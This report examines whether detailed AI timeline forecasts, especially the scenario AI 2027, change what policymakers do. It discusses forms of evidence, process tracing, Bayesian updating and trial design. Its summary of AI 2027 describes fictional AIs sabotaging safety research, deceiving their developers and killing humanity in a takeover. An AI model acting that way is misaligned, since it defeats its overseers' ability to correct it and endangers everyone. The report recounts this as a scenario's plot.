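# Do detailed forecasts of AI timelines change what decision-makers do?

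## What are long-form AI forecasts, and what would it mean for one to change a decision?

A long-form AI forecast is a detailed written prediction of when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive and what will follow. Researchers, small nonprofits and bloggers have published many of them since 2020, some with simulation code and some written as stories. Most focus on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, or of superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. Writers define these terms differently, so two forecasts with different dates don't always disagree.

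Forecasts of AI timelines often differ by a lot. In a 2025 post from Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, the writer gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work. The same post cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything within two or three years, and the economist William Nordhaus, who thought it might take more than a century. A government that believed Amodei ought to be doing very different things this year from one that believed Nordhaus, which is the basic case for thinking that forecasts should matter to people in power. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether they do.

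### Dates, stories and probabilities

Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) defines forecasting as making structured, probabilistic predictions about future events. In AI, the word covers at least three kinds of work, and each gives decision-makers something different.

An AI timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution over dates, of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Some researchers build models to produce these forecasts. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors framework. *Powerful Predictions*, a blogger's 2025 survey of who uses AI forecasts, lists it among the foundations of the field. Cotra estimated how much computation biological systems such as the brain perform, and used that to estimate how much a developer would need to train an AI of comparable ability. She then projected cheaper hardware,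 better algorithms and bigger budgets to estimate when developers could afford the training run. The result is a wide range of possible dates, and the spread can matter more than the median. If a new testing agency takes four years to staff, its founders need to know the chance that AGI arrives within four years, which they can't work out from a median of 2045 alone.

A scenario is a detailed, dated story of one way the future could go, not necessarily the most likely one. *AI 2027* (2025) is a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. It starts with clumsy AI assistants in mid-2025 and forks into two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played simulations of the run-up to AGI) and comments from more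 than 100 people.

The team behind *AI 2027* later added a note that 2027 was their modal year for AGI, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later, so the title isn't a prediction that AGI will arrive that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team, told readers on the AI Futures Project blog that his own median was 2028 and recalled that his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2030 or 2032. The story's details are even less certain. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team knew that many specifics were individually unlikely. For instance, they picked one particular set of goals for the AIs in the story but gave it perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. Five independent guesses at 20% each would all come true about once in 3,000 tries, so the whole story is very unlikely to happen.

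The chain of events in a scenario can be useful to a decision-maker even if the year is wrong. At the start of the tabletop exercise that accompanies *AI 2027*, an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy of it. A legislator who has never thought about that sequence can ask whose job it is to prevent the theft and what the government would do the week after.

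The simplest of these products is the judgmental forecast, a probability that people give on a stated question, as in forecasting tournaments and expert panels. The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, runs one such panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. As a reply under the LessWrong copy of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* notes, most of the value of this type lies in a number that answers a well-defined question, and the method often pools the views of many people who each spent little time on it. A decision-maker can compare that number with a threshold. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $50 billion. It pays for itself if the chance of the loss is above 2%. A panel would therefore change what an official should do if it moved her estimate from 1% to 3%, but not if it moved her estimate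 from 10% to 30%.

In practice, people mix these methods. The *AI 2027* team supplemented its story with a timeline model, and forecasters hired from the firm FutureSearch supplied independent estimates. A commenter on *Why is Tetlock-style judgmental forecasting so popular within EA* ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that funds much of this work) points out that the British government has a Futures Toolkit, and that officials and journalists rely more on scenario planning and scanning for early signs of change than on tournament-style probabilities, although Britain also runs an internal forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar. Someone who calls forecasting useless may mean only one of these methods.

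### Who decides, and what they can decide

In this report, a decision-maker is someone who can use public authority or commit money, computing power or staff. Legislators can pass or block laws, set agency budgets and summon company executives to hearings. Presidents, ministers and the officials under them can restrict exports of AI chips, write testing rules, buy or refuse to buy AI systems, and negotiate with other governments. The heads of AI companies decide what to train, how much computing power to spend on safety work, and whether and when to release a model. Funders, mostly philanthropic foundations in this field, decide which research groups and advocacy organisations get the money to operate.

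The head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, estimated in *The current bottleneck is political will* (July 2026) that the beliefs of some 100 to 1,000 people will settle how far governments go on AI. The post itself warns that this is a guess from someone who lobbies these people for a living. If it's even roughly right, a forecast read by only a few dozen people could greatly influence policy, while one with an enormous general readership could have no influence on it.

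### From an inbox to a vote

Influence here means counterfactual influence, the difference between what a decision-maker decided and what she would have decided if the forecast had not existed. Several things must happen before a published forecast changes a decision. Suppose a senator plans to vote against a bill that would make AI companies report dangerous incidents to a federal agency, and somebody sends her office a 70-page scenario.

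1. Reach. The scenario lands in the inbox of the aide who covers technology.
2. Reading. The aide takes in enough of it to explain the argument to someone else. This is less likely than it sounds. The organiser of a competition for policy briefs, writing in *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, pictures an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. The aide might instead pick up the argument from a podcast or a video about the scenario, which does the same job.
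3. Changed belief. The aide had assumed that AI able to do her own work was decades away. She now thinks it could come within five years, and she half persuades the senator.
4. Changed priority. The senator gives the subject staff time and a place on her agenda, which means taking them away from something else. Plenty of people believe a problem is serious and never get this far.
5. Changed action. She votes for the bill.
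6. Changed outcome. The bill becomes law when it would otherwise have failed, and companies report incidents they would have kept quiet. If the bill passes by twenty votes, her switch made no difference to the law.

Evidence that a forecast has reached one step doesn't show that it has reached the next. Download counts are evidence only of reach. A quotation in a speech suggests that someone read at least a page, though a speechwriter may just have needed a quotation. The head of CeSIA counts 40 current members of Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control over AI, about 7% of the total, but places only about three of them at the more advanced stage of conviction that the post calls Level 3. The count of 40 is a real sign that the topic has reached Congress, but it is very weak evidence of how those members would vote.

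The losses also compound. Suppose, for illustration, that half the offices at each step go on to the next. Of 1,000 offices that receive the scenario, 500 read it, 250 change their minds, 125 change their priorities and about 62 act differently. The share that reads it is probably far below half.

A forecast's influence also depends on what would have happened without it. Perhaps the senator's party leadership told her to support the bill the same week, in which case the scenario had no influence on her vote, even if the aide sincerely believes it did. Or perhaps a newspaper would have convinced the aide three months later, in which case the scenario only convinced the aide sooner. That could matter a lot or not at all, depending on when the vote took place. It is also possible to underestimate a forecast's influence. *Powerful Predictions* found three explicit references to Epoch AI's research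 in government policy documents, but acknowledges that other policy work may rely on forecasts without citing them. An aide who learned of a forecast second-hand may not know there is a source to cite.

### The dispute

In 2025, people on several AI forums were arguing about whether long forecasts are worth the effort. On LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers post, one user complained that elaborate scenario-building had become prestigious while forecasters were already near the limits of what anyone can know. Another user agreed in a short comment that made three claims specific enough to check.

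The commenter thought that people in the field do too much forecasting and too little planning for a sudden shift in political will, and that meetings and conversations with policymakers do more good than long documents. The commenter also thought that many details of the future are nearly impossible to predict, and that many others wouldn't change what anyone with power over the race to AGI should do.

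These claims were about where the next hour or dollar should go. The commenter expressed admiration for the team and granted that *AI 2027* can move discussion forward and perhaps draw in new people. But the commenter thought the team spent too much of its time on the text and too little on arranging meetings, building a presence in Washington and drafting policy recommendations. In the example of the senator's office, the commenter grants the early steps but doubts those from changed priority onward.

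In *Powerless Predictions*, from April 2025, Leicht also wrote that AI policy work is remarkably insensitive to the specifics of sophisticated predictions. Leicht concluded that policy organisations should take the risk of acting on such predictions, rather than that forecasters should make fewer of them. In an exchange under *Enough about AI timelines*, from the same month, one participant accepted that more work should perhaps go elsewhere, but only insofar as the talent and money behind timeline models could be put to other uses. Moving the talent may be hard, because someone who is good at modelling computing costs may be a poor lobbyist.

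Kokotajlo has said much the same about himself. When readers of the AI Futures Project blog pressed him on why he wasn't courting powerful people, he ranked being correct as the team's first priority, explaining the ideas clearly and engagingly to a wide audience second, and targeting specific powerful groups "maybe third". He added that the team does talk to people in government, that he isn't skilled at advocacy, and that he was open to being persuaded that the strategy is wrong. The LessWrong comment also slightly overstates the contrast between writing and meeting. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, congressional staffers, journalists and researchers from the big AI companies have taken part in its four-hour tabletop exercises.

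On the *AI 2027* site, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, so they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, even though that meant depicting one future among many. They said that working through the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and that concrete predictions let others check years later who was right. They compared the exercise to the American military's war games over Taiwan. They also wanted to start a debate. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, which Lunt wrote in response, quotes the co-author Scott Alexander hoping that readers would find the scenario totally wrong "and write their own thing".

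A defender in the LessWrong thread argued instead that the details are mostly there to make the story concrete, because outsiders grasp a worked example more easily than a probability distribution. That is hard to reconcile with the forecast's website, where the authors state that their goal is predictive accuracy. If the details are a teaching device, the complaint that nobody can predict them matters much less, and the main question is whether officials learned anything. If they are predictions, their accuracy matters, as does whether anyone could act on them.

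The dispute has since spread to forecasting in general. A former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold argued in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that, after years of generous funding, nobody could point to demonstrably better decisions. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its research had informed some very important decisions, but that it could not make many of the details public.

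## How could one tell that a forecast changed a decision?

Suppose the senator in the earlier example votes for the incident-reporting bill, and the people who wrote the 70-page scenario announce that they changed her vote. Nobody can observe how she would have voted without the scenario, so we can only look for facts that are likely if it changed her vote and unlikely if it didn't. Most of the evidence people offer for a forecast's influence is about as likely whether or not the forecast changed the decision.

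### Why the usual evidence is weak

Page views are the easiest evidence to collect, but they don't show whether a reader was a Senate aide or a student. In Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, an interview about how to judge political advocacy, the political scientist Steven Teles called counts of downloads, page impressions and retweets "vanity metrics". He thought they came from anxiety, because people feel there must be some traceable link between a report and a change in policy.

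A citation is evidence that a forecast changed a decision only if the decision-maker knew of the forecast before deciding. If a senator decided in March to back a bill because an AI agent broke into a company in her state, and her speechwriter found the forecast in May, the forecast had no effect on her decision. This may well be the normal case. According to notes from a guest lecture by Carol Weiss, who ran six studies of how officials use research, politicians most commonly use research to support a position they already hold (*Evaluation's Impact*, MIT OpenCourseWare).

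Invitations to give briefings have a similar problem. An office has usually decided that the subject deserves its time before it invites a forecaster, so the invitation may be a result of the changed priority rather than evidence that the forecaster caused it.

An official's praise is better evidence, at least if she gives it in private and has nothing to gain. But she may not know what moved her. *Evaluation for Decisions*, Weiss's 1987 address to the American Evaluation Association, describes asking people in authority what information they needed. They found it remarkably hard to predict what would make a difference, and fell back on answers that sounded acceptable where they worked. School staff tended to ask for student test scores, even when the scores had nothing to do with the issue. This difficulty is a reason to be cautious about people's recollections of what changed their minds.

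The authors' own accounts of their influence are the weakest evidence, even when the authors are honest. They hear from readers who liked the work and rarely from those who stopped reading early. They also need funding, which can encourage them to overstate their success. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Teles and Mark Schmitt wrote that many groups claim to be the decisive force behind any new law, though no successful campaign is the work of one organisation. Some authors have better evidence but can't publish it because the official spoke in confidence. Outsiders can't distinguish a secret success from no success, so they should give such claims only a little weight.

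The hardest problem is that forecasters and officials react to the same events. Suppose a company releases a model in April that can do a week of programming unaided. A forecaster moves her median date for AGI two years earlier and publishes a new report in May. A congressman who saw the same model calls a hearing in June. The hearing follows the report and takes up the same worries, but it would have happened without the report. The report's influence is especially hard to isolate in AI, because forecasters tend to publish alarming updates just after alarming progress, when officials are also most likely to act.

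### Direct, conceptual and political use

People disagree about whether forecasts influence anyone partly because they mean different things by "influence." Weiss distinguishes at least three kinds of use.

In direct use, an official with a decision to make reads the research and does something different as a result. For example, an agency head reads that there is a 20% chance of AGI within four years and hires temporary staff, because building a permanent testing team would take too long. Weiss thought this was rare. According to AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 paper, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, she listed the conditions that must all hold before a commissioned study can settle a decision. There must be a well-defined decision that depends on information, and people with the authority to make it. The findings must be clear, well supported and easy to understand, must arrive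 while those people are still considering the issue, and must not run against strong political interests. She found that when a single study did have a direct effect, it was usually on a low-level, narrow decision.

AI timelines do badly against that list. A probability distribution that covers forty years is rarely clear-cut, and serious forecasters contradict one another.

Conceptual use means that research changes how officials see a problem without settling any particular choice. Conaway, who has long worked to connect research and policy, cites Weiss's 1977 observation that officials use research more to orient themselves than to find solutions. Conaway thinks conceptual use is probably far more common than direct use. A defence official who reads a scenario about the theft of an AI model might start to think of AI companies as military targets. Two years later that idea could shape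 a dozen small choices about security rules, and she may have forgotten where she got it. Weiss called the slow spread of such ideas "enlightenment". She reported that a single study rarely changes the direction of the programme it evaluated, but that decision-makers strongly believe ideas from research influence them. Their belief is only testimony about their own thinking, though Weiss thought case studies broadly supported it.

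In political use, as with the speechwriter, someone has already taken a position and wants support for it. Agencies sometimes also use research to deflect criticism, for instance by commissioning a study of AI risk so that they can say they are dealing with it. Political use can still influence decisions. Weiss noted that research can strengthen allies' support, persuade people who are undecided and occasionally sway an opponent. If our senator had already made up her mind but used the scenario to win over three colleagues, it may have changed the law even though it didn't change her vote.

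A claim that officials "used" a forecast means little unless it specifies the kind of use. The National Academies' *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) describes "use" as an elusive term whose meaning varies between institutions.

Conceptual use is also the hardest kind of use to assign a date to. Weiss observed that many decisions have no formal moment of choice. Offices take small steps that close off options, and people see only in retrospect that they made a decision. An evaluator may therefore find no particular day when a forecast changed AI policy, even if the forecast mattered.

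The delay between research and a change in decisions can be long. Weiss's lecture covered DARE, a programme in which American police officers visited schools for an hour a week to warn children off drugs. At least 60% of school districts ran it. Randomised evaluations then found that children who took part were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers, but the districts carried on. Weiss's team interviewed the people responsible in 16 districts across four states. Some had kept DARE because they had never expected it to stop drug use and valued the friendly contact between children and police. But many others were cutting the programme back or ending it, eight years after the first negative evidence. Weiss thought the research had finally influenced them. She also noted that teenage drug use no longer felt like a crisis, which could also explain the change.

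### Looking for traces

Historians and political scientists often have to explain a single event that nobody can rerun, such as a vote. One method they use is process tracing, which tests a causal claim about a single case by looking for the evidence that each rival explanation would leave. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) teaches this detective-like reasoning partly through a Sherlock Holmes story.

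The investigator first lists rival explanations for the senator's vote. The scenario may have persuaded her, her party's leaders may have told her how to vote, or the break-in at the local company may have frightened her. Each of these would leave different traces in her calendar, her staff's emails and successive drafts of her speeches. The investigator then asks how much each possible trace could prove. Collier sorts the evidence into four tests, according to whether a claim must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it. They are listed below with examples for the senator's vote.

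| Test | Example | If the claim passes | If the claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | She mentions the scenario in a speech | The claim becomes slightly more likely | The claim becomes slightly less likely |
| Hoop | The scenario or its argument reached her office before she settled on her vote | The claim survives, but nothing confirms it | The claim is false |
| Smoking gun | A staff memo from the week she switched recommends a yes vote and gives the scenario as the reason | Strong confirmation | The claim is only somewhat weaker, since offices don't write everything down |
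| Doubly decisive | A complete and accurate log of her voting intentions and reasons shows that the scenario switched her from "no" to "yes" | Confirms the claim and rules out the rivals | The claim is false, since such a log would have shown the switch |

BetterEvaluation, a website for evaluators, points out that evidence of the last kind is rarely available in practice. The hoop test is underrated. It is often easy to find out when an office settled its position, and if that was before the forecast came out, one can rule out the forecast's influence. Almost everything people usually cite as evidence of a forecast's influence is a straw in the wind.

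Collier warns against treating the categories rigidly, because how much a trace proves depends on what else the investigator knows. A 2019 addendum to the article adds that rival explanations don't always exclude one another. The break-in may have made the senator want to do something about AI, and the scenario may have convinced her that this bill was the right response. In that case both were necessary for her vote, and it would be a mistake to ask which was the real cause.

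Process tracing can explain how a cause produced an effect but can't estimate the net effect of a programme, according to *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, from IIED, a research institute on environment and development. This limit matters for funders because an investigator could prove that a scenario changed one vote without knowing how many votes the next scenario will change.

### A worked example

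An investigator can put numbers on these judgments with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The following example uses made-up numbers to assess the claim that a scenario changed what a legislator wrote into her bill.

Before looking at any evidence, the investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that the claim is true. Then the legislator mentions the scenario in an interview. The investigator guesses that she would do this 60% of the time if the scenario had influenced her bill and 30% of the time if it hadn't, since legislators also mention things that they have merely heard of. The new probability is

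(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 18%.

Among 1,000 such legislators, the scenario would influence 100, of whom 60 would mention it. Of the 900 it didn't influence, 270 would also mention it. So of the 330 who mention it, only 60, or about 18%, would have been influenced by it.

Now the bill comes out, and it contains an odd provision that the scenario had proposed: companies must tell a federal agency within 72 hours if an AI system tries to copy itself to an outside computer. The investigator thinks there was a 20% chance of this provision if the scenario influenced the bill, because most influence is vaguer than that, and a 1% chance if it didn't. Then

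(0.2 × 0.18) / (0.2 × 0.18 + 0.01 × 0.82) ≈ 82%.

The mention was twice as likely with influence as without, and the provision was 20 times as likely, so the provision accounts for most of the increase in the probability of influence. If the bill had come out without the provision, that probability would have fallen only from 18% to about 15%, because the scenario could easily have influenced the bill in some other way.

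The 82% result assumes that the two clues are independent once one knows whether there was influence. Among legislators whom the scenario didn't influence, those who mention it must be no more likely than the rest to include the provision. This could easily be false. Suppose an advocacy group came up with the 72-hour rule, and its lobbyist gives offices a folder containing a draft of the rule and a copy of the scenario. An office that accepts the folder becomes more likely both to mention the scenario and to adopt the rule, even if nobody there opens the scenario. If this raises the chance that an uninfluenced office includes the provision from 1% to 5%, the final probability of influence drops to 47%. If the rule had been circulating in Washington for years and that chance was 10%, the final probability drops to 31%.

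Investigators may also be tempted to pick the clue after seeing the bill. A long scenario might contain 50 proposals. If each has a 1% chance of turning up in a bill by coincidence, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 40%, so an investigator who looks for any match will often find one. The usual remedy is to choose the clues and set both probabilities before collecting any evidence. Itad's *Bayesian confidence updating* lists this as a special feature of the method because it helps keep the evaluator's hopes from influencing the result. Evaluators have tried the approach on real campaigns. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* describes a version by Befani and Stedman-Bryce, whose 2017 article illustrates it with an evaluation of a campaign for universal health care in Ghana.

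The inputs to this calculation are guesses. A sceptic who starts at 1% rather than 10% ends at 29% rather than 82% on the same evidence. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, concede that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously, but they value the method for training researchers' intuition and showing where two people disagree. That seems right to me here, if one reads "82%" as "probably, unless the lobbyist's folder existed".

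Political scientists still argue about the method. *Updating Bayesian(s)* (2020) challenges several of its supporters' claims, including that researchers can draw causal conclusions while going back and forth between evidence and theory. *Understanding Bayesianism* (2021) defends the method and tries to clarify, among other things, whether the competing hypotheses have to exclude each other. In practice, someone studying a forecast can compare two hypotheses that do exclude each other, however many other causes were at work: the bill would have been different without the scenario, or it would have been the same.

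### How evaluators of advocacy handle credit

People who fund political campaigns have faced this problem for much longer than people who fund AI forecasts. Teles and Schmitt think that evaluating a single advocacy project is almost impossible. They compare the American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions. Both campaigns spent many years and a great deal of money, and both built broad coalitions. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt say the difference may have been mostly luck. An evaluator who looked only at the health care campaign would have credited its success to tactics that the climate campaign had also used.

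They advise funders to judge a whole portfolio of grants over the longest feasible period, so that good and bad luck average out. They also advise evaluating organisations rather than individual projects. Their ideal evaluator is like an intelligence analyst who knows the people involved and has learned which of them to believe.

Some of this applies to forecasting. A funder could reasonably ask whether officials call a forecasting group when they have a question, which is a better sign of influence than what happens to any one report. But averaging over a portfolio only removes luck that differs from one grant to the next. If a funder supports ten AI forecasting groups and a frightening model release makes officials listen to all ten, the whole portfolio will look successful for reasons unrelated to the groups. An evaluator's trained judgment is also awkward to rely on in a small field,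 where the people best placed to judge are often friends of the forecasters.

Other contributors to the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* rejected the idea that evaluating advocacy is more art than science, and said their own experience contradicted it. *Assessing Advocacy*, also in the *Review*, offers funders a structured framework for comparing campaigns, to be used alongside expert judgment. Another response there accepts much of what Teles and Schmitt say and describes a more modest approach, in which evaluators help advocates write down how they expect change to happen and later check which assumptions were wrong. Forecasters ought to find this easy, since they already write down their predictions.

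### Stronger designs

Unlike most campaigners, forecasters choose when to publish and whom to brief, which makes several better studies possible.

One method is a panel survey, in which researchers ask the same officials for their beliefs before and after a forecast comes out. Suppose 200 committee staff give their probability of AGI by 2035 in January, a scenario is published in April, and the researchers ask again in July. Those who read the scenario have gone from 20% to 35%, and those who didn't have gone from 20% to 30%. The scenario's estimated effect is therefore 5 points rather than 15, because something else moved both groups by 10. Even the 5 points are doubtful, since staff who choose to read a long scenario may have been more ready to change their minds. The survey also measures only beliefs, which can change without changing how anyone votes.

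Another method is to look for shared text. Software can split a forecast and thousands of bills into overlapping runs of, say, eight words, and list the runs they share. Researchers then discard standard legal phrases and check whether the remaining wording appeared anywhere before the forecast. An unusual passage that first appeared in the forecast is nearly conclusive evidence that the forecast influenced the bill's text. But most forecasts contain little that could be pasted into a law, and an aide who takes an idea from one will usually reword it. Finding no shared text is therefore very weak evidence against conceptual use.

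Decision logs are better for detecting a change of mind. Before she knows the outcome, an official writes down what she intends to do, why, how sure she is and what would change her mind. If she revises the entry after reading a forecast, the log provides a dated record that doesn't depend on her memory. Logs could also ease the problem of confidentiality, because an outside reviewer could read them under a promise of secrecy and publish only totals, such as the number of decisions in which an official changed her plan after a briefing. The main difficulty is getting officials to agree to keep them, since few will want a written record of their doubts, particularly if a journalist or a court could later demand it.

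A randomised trial is the best protection against common causes. Researchers draw lots to decide which offices get a copy of the forecast or a briefing on it now, and which get it a year later. New models, newspaper stories and instructions from party leaders affect both groups alike on average, so a difference between them larger than chance would explain must come from the forecast. Researchers have already run experiments that gave officials other kinds of information, so a trial like this is feasible.

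Once a forecast is public, nobody can keep the comparison group in such a trial from hearing about it, so the trial measures only the effect of an extra copy or an extra meeting. If a scenario had changed how all of Washington talks about AI, both groups would have shifted together and the trial would show no effect.

### How many offices a trial would need

The number of decision-makers is a serious problem. Suppose that 10% of offices would take some action anyway, such as co-sponsoring a bill, and that a forecast raises this to 15%. That would be an impressive result for a document. By the usual standards, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of offices they need in each group is roughly

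(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for those two error rates. Two groups make about 1,360 offices, and Congress has only 535 voting members. If researchers enrolled every one of them and split them in half, they would have about a 40% chance of detecting the effect. They could reliably detect it only if the forecast nearly doubled the rate of action, from 10% to about 18%. A trial in Congress that finds nothing is therefore poor evidence that forecasts do nothing.

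State legislatures are a better place to test this, because they have more than 7,000 members in total and many legislatures consider bills on AI. Even so, there are fewer offices to spare than it seems. If only half the offices that receive the forecast take in its argument, the average effect falls from 5 points to 2.5, and each group needs about 2,500 offices. This is a good reason to test briefings, because the researchers can at least confirm that somebody heard the argument.

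Legislators also talk to each other. If an office that got the briefing shares it with one that didn't, the comparison is spoiled, so researchers may prefer to assign whole chambers to one group or the other. But members of the same chamber tend to act alike, so each one adds less information. If 2% of the variation in what legislators do lies between chambers, a chamber of 75 members provides only about as much information as 30 independent legislators, and the number needed per group rises from 680 to about 1,700. The states have enough legislators for that, but not for a trial with both problems at once, which would need over 12,000.

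The most convincing study would combine these methods. Before publishing, the forecasters would name the decisions they hope to affect and the unusual proposals they would count as evidence, and estimate how likely each is with and without their work. Someone with no stake in the answer would survey state legislators and their staff, brief a random selection of chambers, and later search the bills from all of them. A few dozen officials would keep logs, so that investigators could trace how the argument spread when something changed. The researchers would also need to wait long enough for effects to appear, because anyone who studied DARE for only a year after the first bad evaluations would probably have concluded that the evidence had no effect.

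## What did AI 2027 change?

If any long AI forecast has changed what a government does, *AI 2027* is a likely candidate. It had far more readers than most work of its kind, including US Vice President JD Vance. There is plenty of evidence that it reached people and some that they read it, but very little that it changed a decision.

### The story and its authors

Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean supplied the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo already had a reputation as a forecaster. In 2021 he had written a blog post describing the next five years of AI, and OpenAI hired him for its policy team a year later, according to *Introducing AI 2027* on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. He left in 2024 after a public split with the company. Lifland told AXRP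 that he wrote the scenario's first draft in early 2024, so the team spent more than a year on it.

In the story, OpenBrain's AIs get better at programming through 2025 and 2026. By early 2026, the company uses them to improve its AI software about 1.5 times as fast as human researchers could alone. In early 2027, the AIs are close to writing all the company's code, and China steals its best model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. The AIs then do more and more of the research to build their successors, so each generation arrives sooner than the last. By December 2027, OpenBrain has superintelligence.

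Meanwhile the AIs have acquired goals nobody intended. Staff find signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, but the company carries on. An employee quits and leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of government officials and company executives then votes on whether to slow down, knowing that China is only a few months behind.

In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. The AIs spread through the company and the government, and robots build factories that build more robots. The American and Chinese AIs arrange what looks like a peace deal but serves only the AIs, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI. The company has only a few months to check the new method, but it works, and the American AI that negotiates with China is on humanity's side.

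The authors thought the race ending was more likely. Lifland said they wrote the other ending partly to see what success would require, and partly because a single grim ending might have made them look more certain than they were. They tried to write an ending in which people slowed down for long enough to be safe even if the technical problem was hard, but they couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that would make it realistic. An official might learn more from that failure than from either published ending.

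Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that AI 2027 was a prediction and "not a recommendation or exhortation". They explained that the story runs faster than their median forecast because it leaves out delays that are each unlikely, even though at least one of them probably will happen. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a stock market crash, a 30% chance of a war over Taiwan and a 30% chance of serious public unrest, and that any of these would delay AGI. A story made of likely events would include none of them, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

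### A million visits

AI 2027 reached a much wider audience than AI safety researchers usually do. A few weeks after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that almost a million people had visited the website and that 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Kokotajlo also appeared on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Team members spoke at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists.

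According to the page for a later podcast interview of Kokotajlo by Rodriguez, over a million people read AI 2027 in its first few weeks. The authors had claimed only visits, and not everyone who visits a page reads it.

AI 2027 reached its largest audience through video. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, released a film about the scenario in 2025. The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December the film had 8.9 million, according to 80,000 Hours' own review, and it later passed 10 million. The average viewer watched 29% of it, or about ten minutes.

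80,000 Hours guessed that an hour spent watching the films could be worth anywhere from a three-hundredth to a third of an hour spent reading its website. The 1.4 million hours that people had watched by December would then equal between 4,700 and 470,000 hours of reading. The team also admits in its review that it has no good data on who watches or whether the films change anyone's behaviour. According to the review, somebody who had been interviewing important people said that *AI 2027* was the one thing that had cut through. That's encouraging, but the remark is anonymous and second-hand, and "cut through" could mean anything from name recognition to a change of mind.

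Many people who did read the scenario seem to have taken in only part of it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that a lot of readers had missed the supplements, five research papers on topics including computing power, timelines and security that were meant to distinguish the work from an ordinary story. In an episode from August 2026, Lifland said the title had led people to focus on the date more than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median. On balance, he thought many readers had moved in the right direction, towards believing that AGI could come quickly. He cited no survey or other measurement, and none of the authors' figures show how many readers changed their minds.

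### What Vance said

In May 2025 Vance gave an interview to Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist. Most of it was about immigration. In *AI #117*, an issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted what Vance said about AI.

Vance began with jobs, saying that cash machines had not put bank tellers out of work, that AI would bring "a relatively slow pace of change", and that truck drivers might end up with better hours and higher pay. He was more worried about lonely teenagers who form attachments to chatbots. He then turned to security and imagined a world in which bank accounts were no longer safe and AI had disrupted communications in space. He said this worried him, and added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

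The guy was Kokotajlo, who had been a guest on Douthat's podcast. Vance started to say that he hadn't listened to the episode, and Douthat told him that anyone who had read the paper had the gist. Douthat then moved on to his last question, so Vance never said what he thought of the scenario. A follow-up question, such as when Vance himself expected AGI, would have been more useful to this inquiry than all the download figures.

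Douthat ended by asking whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He wondered whether China would pause too, and said that if it didn't, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He also said the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped Pope Leo and the Catholic Church would provide it.

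This is good evidence that Vance read at least some of the scenario. He brought it up himself, in an interview about other things, and had little to gain by inventing it. But he didn't name the work or mention anything that happens in it, and busy politicians sometimes say they have read a document when they have only read an aide's summary. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who pointed out that senior politicians will read something about AI anyway, so it might as well be a serious essay rather than a generic news explainer. If McKenzie is right, it was useful for Vance to read the scenario even if he only skimmed it.

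The 80,000 Hours film, presented by Floyd, uses a clip of the remark as proof that politicians in Washington had listened. In the clip, Vance says he is worried and then immediately mentions the paper, so a viewer would naturally assume that the scenario worried him. In the interview, he was talking about hacking, bank accounts and satellites. Those worries overlap with *AI 2027*, and Alexander lists cyberwarfare among the subjects he came to take more seriously while working on it, but a vice president also hears about cyberattacks from his own intelligence agencies.

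### Two readings of his answer

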